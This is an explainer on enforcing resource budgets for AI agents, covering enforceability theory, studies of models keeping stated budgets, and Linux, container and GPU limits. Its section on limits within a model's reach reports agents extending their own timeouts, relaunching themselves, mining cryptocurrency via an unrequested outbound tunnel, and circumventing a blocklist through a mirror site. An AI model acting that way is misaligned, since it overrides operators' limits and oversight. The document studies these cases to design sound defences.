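# Enforcing compute, memory and time budgets for AI services in the execution environment

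## What a resource budget is and where it can be enforced

A resource budget is the total amount of a computing resource that a task may use. The resource can be processor time, memory, elapsed time, money, or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Budgets are harder to set for AI services than for ordinary programs because one request can trigger hundreds of model calls, run other programs, and start other AI systems that use resources of their own.

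The idea of AI as a set of bounded services owes much to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that advanced AI could arrive as a growing collection of services, without the need for a single general agent pursuing its own aims. A service here is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler wrote that services are typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The wiki of the online forum LessWrong uses the same three bounds to define an AI service, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unbounded period.

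Neither wording makes any system bounded. Drexler expects bounds because of design and competition. Developers who try to limit computation when they optimise a system will tend to remove whatever the task does not need. That may well be true of most services, but a single run could still go on all night. The tools that developers use to build agents today have no built-in bound either. *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists settings for the maximum number of turns and the maximum cost, and both default to "No limit". Unless the developer sets a limit, the loop runs until the model finishes.

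### Models, agents and the machines they run on

A language model takes text as input and generates text in response. Software first converts the input text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for entries in a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. A model call sends the model a prompt and returns one response. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in a single call.

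On its own, a model answers once and stops. To get work done, it needs tools, which are operations that another program carries out at the model's request, such as running a command or searching the web. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the prompt to the model. If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. The model and the harness together make an agent. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a task.

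The term "harness" has no settled meaning. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people use it only for the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while several products use it for everything except the model. The broad sense suits budgeting because it separates the conventional code from the model, whose next output nobody can predict with certainty.

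The context window limits each model call but not an agent's total work. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. When the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

The tools run on a computer as processes, which are running programs with their own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides processor time among processes, allocates and reclaims memory, and controls access to the hardware. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, compare the software that runs agents to an operating system, since both schedule work and manage permissions. But this software, the harness, is itself a process that a kernel can stop. The comparison hides this difference, which is important for budgets.

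Containers and virtual machines both run programs in a separate environment. A container's processes run directly on the host's kernel, which restricts what they can see and use. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on top of a hypervisor. CyberDefenders' *Containerization* explains that the hypervisor is a layer of software that presents virtual processors, memory and devices to that operating system.

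### Amounts held, amounts used up, and rates

A memory limit caps how much a process holds at one time, so a process can repeatedly take 3 GB and release it without exceeding a limit of 4 GB. In a similar example from Google Cloud's quota documentation, a customer whose project has a quota of 100 virtual machines already has 99 and requests ten more. The request will keep failing until the customer deletes nine of the existing machines. Google's limits on how many long operations can run at once work the same way, because an operation frees its place when it ends.

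Processor time and tokens cannot be recovered once used. Ending a process does not return the seconds of computation it used, and deleting a response does not return its tokens. A task that has used its whole budget must therefore stop unless it is granted more.

A rate limit caps usage per period. In Google's example, a customer may make 1,000 requests a day, and the count resets at midnight Pacific time. Rate limits protect a shared system from bursts but don't cap total usage, so a program that runs for a month can make about 30,000 requests without exceeding the limit. Adding a deadline indirectly caps the total. At 100,000 tokens a minute, for example, a task that must end within 30 minutes can use at most three million tokens. The usefulness of that cap depends on how many tokens the task was expected to need.

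### The example: a service that repairs code

Consider a service that repairs code, which will supply the numbers for the worked examples throughout. A client gives it a repository (the files of a software project) and gets back a patch, a list of changes to those files. Inside, an agent runs the project's tests, reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Anthropic's documentation walks through a tiny repair of this sort that takes four turns of the loop. A real repository can take far more. The operator allows each repair the following:

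| Amount | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor cores | Rate | All the task's processes together |
| 4 GB of memory | Held | All the task's processes together |
| 30 minutes | Used up | Clock time from receiving the repository to returning the patch |
| One million tokens | Used up | Input and output of every model call, including the sub-agents' calls |
| Four direct sub-agents | Used up | Agents that the main agent starts during the whole task |

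Two cores count as a rate because they supply at most two seconds of processor time per second of elapsed time. Over 30 minutes that comes to at most 60 core-minutes, a total that is not listed but follows from two of the rows.

The 30 minutes are clock time because the client is waiting. Docker's *Budget* describes an agent harness that instead counts only the time agents spend working, so that a limit does not run out while the user reads and types.

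Tokens need the most care, because there are at least two ways to count them. A typical harness resends the whole conversation with every call. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *g* tokens of model output and tool results, call number *k* takes in *P* + (*k* − 1)*g* tokens, and *n* calls take in *nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2. With *P* = 5,000 and *g* = 2,000, thirty calls take in 150,000 + 870,000 = 1,020,000 tokens. The repair service counts everything it sends and receives, so it runs out of budget on the thirtieth call at the latest. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a different count, which includes only what is new to the model. By that count, the same thirty calls use about 60,000 tokens. Neither count matches the bill exactly, because providers can store and reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

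The limit in the last row applies only to direct sub-agents. Finished sub-agents still count toward it, so the main agent can start only four in total. But sub-agents can call further sub-agents, and if each of the four starts four more, there will be twenty.

### Budgets, hard limits and alerts

A budget is an amount of compute, memory or time, and a hard limit is a rule that enforces it by stopping, slowing or refusing work when use reaches a set amount, whatever the model does. An alert is a message that use has reached that amount, but it doesn't stop the work. An enforcement point is the component that measures use and can stop it, such as a kernel or a provider's server.

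Product names do not follow these definitions, and the same name can change its meaning. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's explanation that requests would continue after spending passed the amount in a setting then called a monthly budget. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that project limits had once stopped traffic but now only sent notifications, and that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this and called the documentation incorrect. This is only one customer's account, but the failure it describes is hard to notice, because a limit that has become an alert without notice looks the same until usage exceeds it.

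OpenAI now offers both spend alerts and hard spend limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification and traffic continues, whereas a hard limit makes the affected requests fail with an error. Google Cloud's billing console offers the same two options, called "Alerts only" budgets and spend caps.

Even a hard limit is rarely exact. In a demonstration for Anthropic's hosted agents, published in *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), the cap was ten cents and the session paused at twelve. Anthropic's server checks between model requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Docker's harness checks between turns, with a similar result. A stop can also miss part of what is running. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that rented machines and storage stay active after a cap is reached and continue to accrue charges. The figure to plan with is therefore the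 configured amount, plus whatever the service can use between two checks, plus the usage of anything the stop does not reach.

### Enforcement points, from the inside out

If the operator buys access to a hosted model, the repair service's model runs on the provider's machines, while its harness and tools run on the operator's. Wherever one puts a limit, one can therefore measure only some of the five amounts.

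The model's instructions are the innermost layer. The operator can write a stated budget there, such as a million tokens for a repair. Anthropic's version adds a running countdown to the conversation, which the model uses to pace its work. Anthropic describes the figure as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may overrun it when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing. Instructions therefore don't strictly enforce a budget, but they are on the list because they are the easiest place to write a limit and are easily mistaken for an enforcement point.

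The harness makes the model calls and starts the tools, so it can add up tokens, track elapsed time and count sub-agents. It can also apply one budget to several agents. In Docker's harness, agents that name the same budget share it, because separate budgets would let a run multiply its total usage by starting more agents. However, a harness does not automatically measure what happens inside a tool, so it counts a test suite that starts fifty processes as one tool call.

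The operating system's kernel tracks the processor time and memory used by each of those fifty processes, and on Linux it can use control groups to limit them as a set. It does not count tokens, because it handles a call to a hosted model as ordinary network traffic.

A hypervisor limits the resources available to everything inside a virtual machine, including its kernel. If the machine has two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, no process in it can get more, even one that has taken over the machine's operating system. But the hypervisor does not track which process belongs to which task, so it can enforce these limits per task only if each task runs in its own virtual machine.

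A gateway is a server that relays model requests from one or more harnesses to the provider. It can count tokens across all of them and refuse a request that would exceed the budget, provided no harness can reach the provider another way. It cannot limit the memory or processor time a test run uses, because the test run does not go through the gateway.

The outermost place to enforce a budget is the provider's account. The provider's servers handle every request made with the customer's credentials, whichever harness sent it, and can cut the customer off. However, account limits are usually too broad to control a single repair. OpenAI's hard spend limits apply to a whole organisation or project and run by the month, so one runaway repair can use up the money that the others needed, and the limit then stops them all. Anthropic's hosted sessions can each have their own budget. The server adds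 up a session's token cost, including its sub-agents, and pauses only that session when it reaches its budget. The operator has to set this budget when creating the session because, as Avilla explains, one cannot be added later.

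## Placing the limit outside the model's control

The operator of the repair service can write "one million tokens" into the model's instructions, or give the same limit to a program that cuts the task off. There is more reason to trust the program, because a hard limit works without predicting how much the task will use. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, and predicting how much an agent will use on a repair is harder still. A counter that stops the task at a million tokens will stop a repair that would have run forever. It will also stop a repair that needed only one more call, because the token count is the same in both cases.

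### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a step that would break the rule. To enforce such a rule, the monitor must be able to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. It must also be able to judge from the past alone, so a run that has broken the rule cannot make up for it later. Finally, every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

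A token budget meets all three. If the steps of a run use *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, … tokens, the rule is that *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ ≤ *B* for every *n*. A run that breaks the rule first exceeds *B* at a definite step, and its total then stays above *B* because no step uses a negative number of tokens.

"The task eventually returns a patch" is a different kind of rule because a monitor can never declare it broken. However long a run has gone without a patch, the next step might produce one. Terminating the run would only guarantee that no patch comes. In Schneider's example from commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

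The result implies that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so a kernel can limit memory while a gateway limits tokens, without coordinating. It also implies that enforcing a stricter rule enforces a looser one. For example, a limit of 900,000 tokens keeps a task under a million, though it will stop some repairs that would have stayed within the million-token budget.

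Time limits are harder to enforce. Schneider's example of an unenforceable safety property is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't help, because the wait continues. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) developed this observation into a general condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They distinguished events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock, and showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an event it can prevent. In their examples, a monitor can enforce a rule that no login may follow a failure until some time has passed, because it can refuse logins. No monitor can enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three units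 of time, because the event that breaks the rule is a clock tick.

A monitor can therefore enforce the repair service's 30-minute limit if it means that no work is done on the task after 30 minutes, because the monitor can refuse every later step. No limit can guarantee that the client will have a patch within that time.

The same distinction applies to tokens. If the harness can measure a call only after the response arrives, it can detect an overrun but not prevent it, as happened with Anthropic's ten-cent cap. To prevent an overrun, the enforcement point has to calculate, before each call starts, the most tokens the call could use.

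### The conditions for a limit to hold

Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, that it can stop the program, and that the program cannot alter the monitor's records or rules. The monitor also needs some memory, but 20 bits are enough to count to a million.

In the repair service, each of these conditions can fail in quite ordinary ways:

- **Seeing every use.** A test script holds its own credentials and calls the provider directly, so the harness never counts those tokens.
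- **Being able to stop it.** The harness ends the agent's loop, but a process that the agent started in the background keeps running.
- **Being out of reach.** The harness keeps its running total in a file inside the repository, which the agent has permission to edit.

None of these failures requires a hostile model.

A stated budget does not meet the conditions, because the model that uses the tokens also decides whether to stop. There is therefore no theoretical guarantee that stated budgets work, and how well they work has to be measured.

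### How well models keep a stated budget

In early tests, models did not reliably keep to token budgets stated in their prompts. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, an arithmetic problem to solve step by step. It used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. They called this rise in token use under a tighter budget "token elasticity" and saw it on other questions and with a second model. They attribute it to models ignoring very tight budgets that they cannot meet. Stated budgets still greatly reduced token use. When the model first estimated a suitable budget for each question, token use fell by 67% on average and accuracy by less than 3%. But the model exceeded even the 50-token budget, which worked best in the arithmetic example, by 72%.

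Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so they have more to cut, but stating a token budget in the prompt does not necessarily make them cut it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 thought for about 8,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems whatever budget the prompt contained. Raising the stated budget from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens lengthened its responses by about 5%.

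Training helps considerably. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used software to insert eight markers into the model's output as it wrote, each showing what fraction of the budget remained. They first trained the model on 41,000 worked solutions that contained the markers. Then they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to favor correct answers whose length came close to the budget. Exceeding the budget reduced the reward 16 times as much as falling short by the same fraction. On 500 mathematics problems, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters finished within a budget of 10,000 tokens 97.2% of the time.

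The model kept to a budget of 2,000 tokens in 79.8% of its answers. An earlier version, trained only with budgets of 6,000 tokens, did so in just 47%. Adherence seems to depend on training with budgets of about the right size. Wen and colleagues enforced the limit in software instead of relying on the model. The software cut off the reasoning at the limit and then allowed 50 more tokens for a final answer.

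*SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that predicts a token budget before each answer and learns to keep to it. This could reduce waste on easy questions, but an operator cannot rely on the budget as an upper limit because the model sets it.

These experiments concern single answers. An agent has to spread its budget over many calls, and it may not know how much it has used. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tried simply telling it. They gave web-search agents a budget for each tool and, after every tool result, added a few lines with the number of calls used and remaining. The agents needed no extra training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working on a set of hard browsing questions, gave these results:

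| Budget per tool | Agent sees its remaining budget | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The table's first and last rows, which are the ones usually compared, show about the same accuracy for 31% less money. The last two rows show that, at the same budget, the agent that could see its balance spent more. Agents without that information stopped early, making about 14 searches on average out of the 100 available. The added lines therefore helped the agent use its budget rather than spend less. Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which adjusts its planning and answer checking to the remaining budget. With 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions. In all of these experiments, a run ended when any budget ran out, regardless of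 what the agent would have done next.

More recent models still run out of budget. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents files with millions of items to label, such as product listings, and allowed ten hours and five million tokens for each file. That was far too little to run the model on every item, so the agents had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a small specialised model. They could check their remaining time and tokens at any point, and their instructions warned that the harness would stop the run when either ran out. Ten models each attempted three tasks twice. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required output file.

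The agents were free to use all five million tokens, so reaching the limit counted as a failure only when they had nothing to show for it. GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight failures. In one of its runs, it reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that made thousands of model calls in sequence, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. The harness detected this use because it counted the script's calls together with the agent's own. A harness that counted only the calls in its own loop would have missed nearly all of them.

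Bad forecasting may be part of the explanation. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' runs without a budget limit, then replayed them and asked the same model at every turn either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. They tested five models on four kinds of task, and in all twenty combinations the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, predictions of success stayed above 70% after the agent had used 60% of the budget, and warnings came only in the last fifth.

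One of the four tasks was fixing reported problems in real software projects, which is close to what the repair service does. The range GPT-5.2 Instant predicted contained the true figure in 44% of successful runs, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.7. These results measure how well the models forecast, not whether they obey a limit, but an agent that predicts it is nearly done has little reason to start wrapping up.

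Overruns are common enough that *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents involving agents.

### When the limit is within the model's reach

The best-known case of an AI system changing its own limit is the AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI, in 2024. It used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results as papers. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes the company's paper on three incidents. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model being trained at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster.

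Many readers took this as an AI system seeking resources and escaping its constraints, but a commenter under the same post examined the code Sakana had released and concluded that the cause was more mundane. The time limit had apparently been part of the experiment file, which the model was instructed to edit, and the released prompts did not forbid changing it. The relaunch looked like a misreading of a confusing instruction about which command would run next, and the storage problem looked like bad judgement. The company's screenshots did not match the released logs, so the commenter's reconstruction is likely but not certain.

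Which reading is right matters little to the person setting a limit, because a time limit in a file that the model edits is part of the task, like any other line of code in that file. In the released version, the limit on experiments is in the harness, which the model apparently cannot change.

The repair service has this problem. Many repositories set a timeout for their own tests, and raising it is sometimes the correct repair, so the agent needs permission to do so. The operator must therefore enforce its 30-minute limit with a clock outside the agent's control. The other two incidents needed limits on the number of processes and on storage. Sakana's paper recommends storage limits, containers and restricted internet access, but its experiments had run with very little of this.

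A more serious case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts from the training servers to probe the internal network, along with traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the alerts coincided with episodes in the training logs in which the agent was calling tools and running code. Without being asked to in any task, the agent had opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside address, of a kind that can bypass filters on incoming traffic, and had mined cryptocurrency on some of the GPUs assigned to the training run.

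This is the team's own account of a model in training, whose reward may have encouraged such behaviour. Still, the match between firewall alerts and logs is better evidence than a screenshot. The case also shows that a budget cannot detect what resources are used for. The GPUs were already allocated to the run, so mining on them need not have exceeded any limit on quantity. The repair service's limit of 60 core-minutes would cap a miner's usage without revealing the mining. A firewall outside the agent's environment exposed ROME, and the isolation boundary should prevent the connection.

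Even an outside monitor needs a complete list of what to refuse. In the labelling experiments of Sonthalia and colleagues, all internet traffic passed through a server that blocked sources containing the answers, with a message telling the agent not to circumvent the block. One agent, running GLM 5.3 Flash, found the main site blocked and went to a mirror site missing from the list, where it knowingly downloaded a model trained partly on the test data. An operator enforcing a token limit makes the same mistake by blocking one route to the provider and leaving another open.

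### What a stated budget is for

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that fixed limits suit agents badly. A limit such as 1 GB of memory stays the same whatever the task is worth, whereas an agent might reasonably use more for a valuable goal and less for a trivial one. Killing an agent can also destroy plans and partial results that took substantial resources to produce. Foster would like an agent that is running low to simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more resources. He also wants enforcement that predicts overruns and intervenes early, because the money may already be spent by the time a process hits its limit.

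The drawbacks he describes are real. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, still stating the budget but disabling the cut-off. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on extracting product details. Other runs barely improved, so the limit was the main obstacle in only some cases.

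Yet very little of this supports letting the agent control the limit. An agent can request more tokens, and a person or program that can see the whole account can decide whether to grant them. If the agent can grant them to itself, the limit has the same weakness as the AI Scientist's timeout. *BAGEN* gives another reason for caution in its forecasts, since an agent that habitually predicts it is almost finished will make a persuasive case for a small increase.

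A harness can still use those forecasts. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run once the model declared the task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The model supplies the forecast and the harness stops the run, so a missed warning wastes tokens but cannot take the task past the hard limit.

The hard limit determines the most a task can use, while the stated budget influences how much useful work the model does within that limit and whether it leaves the task in a usable state. An operator who needs both should set the stated budget below the hard limit. In the repair service, the first prompt is 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, so 25 calls use at most 775,000 tokens of input and output, and the next three use at most another 177,000. If the operator states a budget of 775,000 tokens and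 enforces a limit of one million, a model that starts to finish on time has three calls to undo a half-made edit, run the tests again and return the patch. That leaves 48,000 tokens, too few for another call, so a model that starts to finish one call late could lose its last step.

The harness can handle that case without relying on the model. It can save the latest version of the files that passes the tests, so that a run that is cut off still returns something, or it can refuse all further tool calls at 775,000 tokens and request only the patch.

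## Limiting processor time, memory and processes on a machine

Linux can limit the memory, processor time and processes that an agent's tools use in two ways. Resource limits, usually called rlimits, mostly apply to one process at a time, while control groups apply to a set of processes. When a process or group reaches a limit, the kernel slows it, refuses a request for more resources or kills a process. A slowed test suite finishes late, many programs crash when a request is refused, and a killed process loses any unsaved work.

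### Limits on one process

The Linux manual pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes more than a dozen resource limits (rlimits), each with a soft limit and a hard limit. The kernel enforces the soft limit, which a process can raise as far as the hard limit. An unprivileged process can lower its hard limit but can never raise it again. Only the hard limit restricts how far a program can raise its own allowance, so an operator should always set it.

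Four rlimits bear on the repair service:

| Rlimit | What the kernel counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLIMIT_AS | Address space of one process | The kernel refuses more memory |
| RLIMIT_CPU | Seconds of processor time that one process has used | A warning signal every second from the lower value, a kill at the upper |
| RLIMIT_NPROC | Threads belonging to one user | The kernel refuses new ones |
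| RLIMIT_FSIZE | Size of any file the process writes | A signal that normally ends the process |

A process's address space is all the addresses it has reserved, whether or not it has stored anything there. Many language runtimes reserve far more than they use, so a limit based on measured memory use can stop a program that would have fit in memory. RLIMIT_RSS, named for the memory a process actually occupies, is not a usable alternative because it has had no effect since version 2.4.30 of the kernel.

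A new process inherits its parent's rlimits, but its usage is counted separately. If each process may use 1 GB of memory, a test suite with 64 processes may use 64 GB. RLIMIT_CPU also applies to each process separately, so a script that moves its work to a new process after every 50 seconds of computation can run forever under a 60-second limit.

Limiting the number of processes as well would cap total memory, but to keep fifty test processes within 4 GB, the operator would have to limit each one to 80 MB of address space, which is too little for most language runtimes. RLIMIT_NPROC also counts processes per user, not per task, so if two repairs run under the same user account, one can use up the limit and leave the other unable to start a process.

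### Limits on a set of processes

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document, describes a control group as a directory in a special file system. An administrator adds a process to the group by writing its process ID to a file in that directory, and every process it starts afterwards begins in the same group. The fifty test processes, and anything they leave running in the background, therefore count towards the same limits without the harness having to find them.

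Other files in the directory set the limits. All of them start at "max", which means no limit.

| File | What the kernel counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| memory.high | Memory the group holds now | The kernel slows the group and reclaims memory |
| memory.max | Memory the group holds now | The kernel reclaims memory, then kills |
| cpu.max | Processor time in each short period | The group waits for the next period |
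| pids.max | Threads that exist now | The kernel refuses new ones |
| io.max | Bytes or operations per second on each disk | The kernel delays reads and writes |

The group's memory includes program data, cached file contents, network buffers and some of the kernel's own data structures. When usage reaches memory.max, the kernel first tries to free some of it, for instance by dropping cached files. If that fails, it normally kills one process and leaves the rest running. An operator who doesn't want the group left partly running can set memory.oom.group, which makes the kernel kill the whole group. Usage can exceed memory.high in extreme conditions, but this never leads to a kill.

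With memory.max at 4 GB, the 64 processes of the earlier example share 4 GB, even if their own rlimits allow more. This limit doesn't cover swap, the disk space to which the kernel moves memory that programs are not using. Swap has a separate limit, memory.swap.max, which the operator must set to zero to keep the total at 4 GB. The operator must also put a process into the group before the process does any work, because memory stays charged to the group that first used it, even if the process moves. Heo calls the memory tracking "not completely water-tight", and the kernel does some work for tasks without charging it to any of them.

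cpu.max takes an amount and a period, both in microseconds. The setting `200000 100000` allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, which is two cores' worth. On a machine with 24 cores, 24 busy threads would use up the allowance in about 8 milliseconds and wait out the other 92.

This limit is a rate, so it doesn't cap the total. Two cores supply one core-hour in 30 minutes, but 48 core-hours a day if nothing ends the run. No control-group file caps the total, and RLIMIT_CPU caps it only for each process. The operator can still cap the total by using two other files. One, cpu.stat, reports how much processor time the group has used since it began. A program outside the group can read it every second and stop the task once the figure passes 3.6 billion microseconds, or 60 core-minutes. With two cores, the task can overrun by about two core-seconds between readings.

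To stop the task, that program writes a 1 to cgroup.kill. The kernel then kills every process in the group and in any groups below it, including processes that are just starting. This also stops background processes that survive when a harness only ends the agent's loop. Writing to cgroup.freeze instead pauses the processes, but they keep their memory.

pids.max is the control that would have contained the AI Scientist's self-relaunching script. It counts threads, so fifty test processes with eight threads each need 400 places. io.max would have done little about the same system's other accident, in which it filled nearly a terabyte of storage, because it limits the speed of writing and not the space taken. At 100 MB a second, a program can write a terabyte in under three hours. Space needs a quota on the file system.

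### Nested groups

Control groups form a tree, and a limit on one group applies to everything below it, whatever the settings further down. Suppose the operator gives a repair 4 GB of memory and puts each of its four sub-agents in a child group with a limit of 2 GB. Linux accepts these limits even though they add up to 8 GB, but the sub-agents together can't use more than the parent's 4 GB.

Nesting also determines which processes the kernel can kill when memory runs out. If the harness and the test suite share a group, a test that uses too much memory can get the harness killed, and the conversation with the model may be lost. The operator can avoid this by creating two child groups, with 0.5 GB for the harness and 3.5 GB for the tools. The parent group then holds no processes of its own, which Linux requires of a group that divides memory among its children. If the tools use too much memory,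 they reach their own limit first, and the kernel kills only processes in their group. The harness keeps running and can report the failed test run to the model.

The limits hold only if the task can't edit them. Linux lets an administrator delegate part of the control group tree to an unprivileged user, who may then create groups inside it and divide up the allowance. The administrator keeps control of the files that set the total allowance. The user also can't move a process out of that part of the tree, because that requires write permission higher up. A task with administrator rights on the host could bypass these restrictions.

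On a developer's laptop, the person setting the limit may lack the rights to create control groups. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that works without them. A supervising program intercepts requests for memory and new processes, ends a process that has reserved too much address space, and repeatedly pauses and resumes the work to limit processor use. The supervisor does not count some memory growth, such as that of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider these limits good enough for buggy code, but they regard control groups as stronger against hostile code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

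### Containers, systemd and Kubernetes

Few operators write to these files by hand. Docker, which runs containers, sets them from its command line. So does systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, and so does Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. The repair service's limits look like this in each, with 512 as an example for the number of threads:

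| File | Docker | systemd | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | `--cpus 2` | `CPUQuota=200%` | `cpu: "2"` |
| memory.max | `--memory 4g` | `MemoryMax=4G` | `memory: 4Gi` |
| pids.max | `--pids-limit 512` | `TasksMax=512` | Set for each machine, not each container |

In Kubernetes, 4G means 4 billion bytes and 4Gi means about 4.3 billion. Docker's "4g" and systemd's "4G" both mean the larger amount. systemd's MemoryHigh setting controls memory.high directly, while the ordinary memory limits in Docker and Kubernetes set the amount at which the kernel kills processes.

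Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives a sample Kubernetes sandbox for scripts that an agent writes while managing a cluster. It allows one core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of disk. No control-group file sets the disk limit, which Kubernetes enforces separately. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so the platform enforces every limit. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, and the amounts are examples rather than recommendations. They may suit short diagnostic scripts, but some test suites need several times as much memory.

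All three tools apply a limit to a container or a service, which may be only part of a task. If a repair task runs its tests in one container and a database in another, each limited to 4 GB of memory, it can use 8 GB in total unless the operator also limits a group that contains both.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has its own memory and its own schedule of work, and the files described so far limit neither. The repair service uses a hosted model, so its operator can block tasks from using GPUs. To do this, the administrator attaches a small program to the control group. The kernel runs the program whenever a process tries to open a device, and refuses access if it returns zero. Limiting GPU use is harder for operators who run their own models or whose tests need a GPU.

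Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, writes in the slides *drm/cgroup memory management* that GPUs were traditionally devices for laptops and desktops. He says cgroups suddenly mattered when servers for AI and scientific computing arrived with eight GPUs in one case.

Linux now has a control called dmem for device memory. It works much like the main-memory files, with a dmem.max in bytes for each memory region. In Heo's example, a group may hold about 1 GB of an Intel card's 8.5 GB. But each GPU's driver has to support dmem. AMD's and Intel's current drivers do, but Kazumara, a commenter on a Lemmy forum, quotes a kernel developer's 2026 blog post as saying that NVIDIA's proprietary driver did not yet. That is a large gap, because NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that run AI models.

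The control is also new. In July 2026, Hellström's *Add reclaim to the dmem cgroup controller* reported that lowering dmem.max below a group's current use had failed without an error, leaving the old limit in force. The patches make the kernel move data off the card to get under the new limit, or return an error if it can't. Airlie's summary of the graphics changes for Linux 7.3, reproduced in *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/drm/Makefile* (August 2026), lists such eviction for AMD's and Intel's drivers, along with a record of peak use. It also lists the first dmem support in nouveau, an open driver for NVIDIA cards, but NVIDIA's own computing software does not run on nouveau.

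GPU drivers also allocate main memory, which the kernel has not traditionally charged to the task's control group. Dave Airlie has posted patches to bring this memory under the ordinary memory limit, starting with AMD's driver. In May 2026, Chanudet (2026) proposed an option, off by default, to count device memory towards the ordinary limit as well, which would suit chips whose processor and GPU share one memory.

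Linux has no control-group file for GPU time. In *DRM scheduling cgroup controller*, Tvrtko Ursulin proposed one that would give each group a weight. The kernel would periodically compare each group's use with its share, every two seconds in his tests, and notify the driver which groups were over their share. In those tests, groups with larger weights got more GPU time, but not in proportion to their weights, and Ursulin does not promise exact shares. The weights also would not cap a group's GPU time, since a group could use whatever the others left idle. The version that Ursulin (2025) posted in September was still a request for comments.

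Kernel developers made a fairer way of sharing GPU time the default for Linux 7.2, but reversed the change shortly before the release. The method measures each program's GPU use, which would have made a control group easier to add. Linux Journal's *Linux 7.2 Reverts DRM Scheduler Change After Serious GPU Regressions* reports that after the change, a game on an AMD card dropped to about ten frames a second or froze, and sometimes the whole desktop stopped responding. The developers went back to running jobs largely in order of arrival and marked the fair method experimental.

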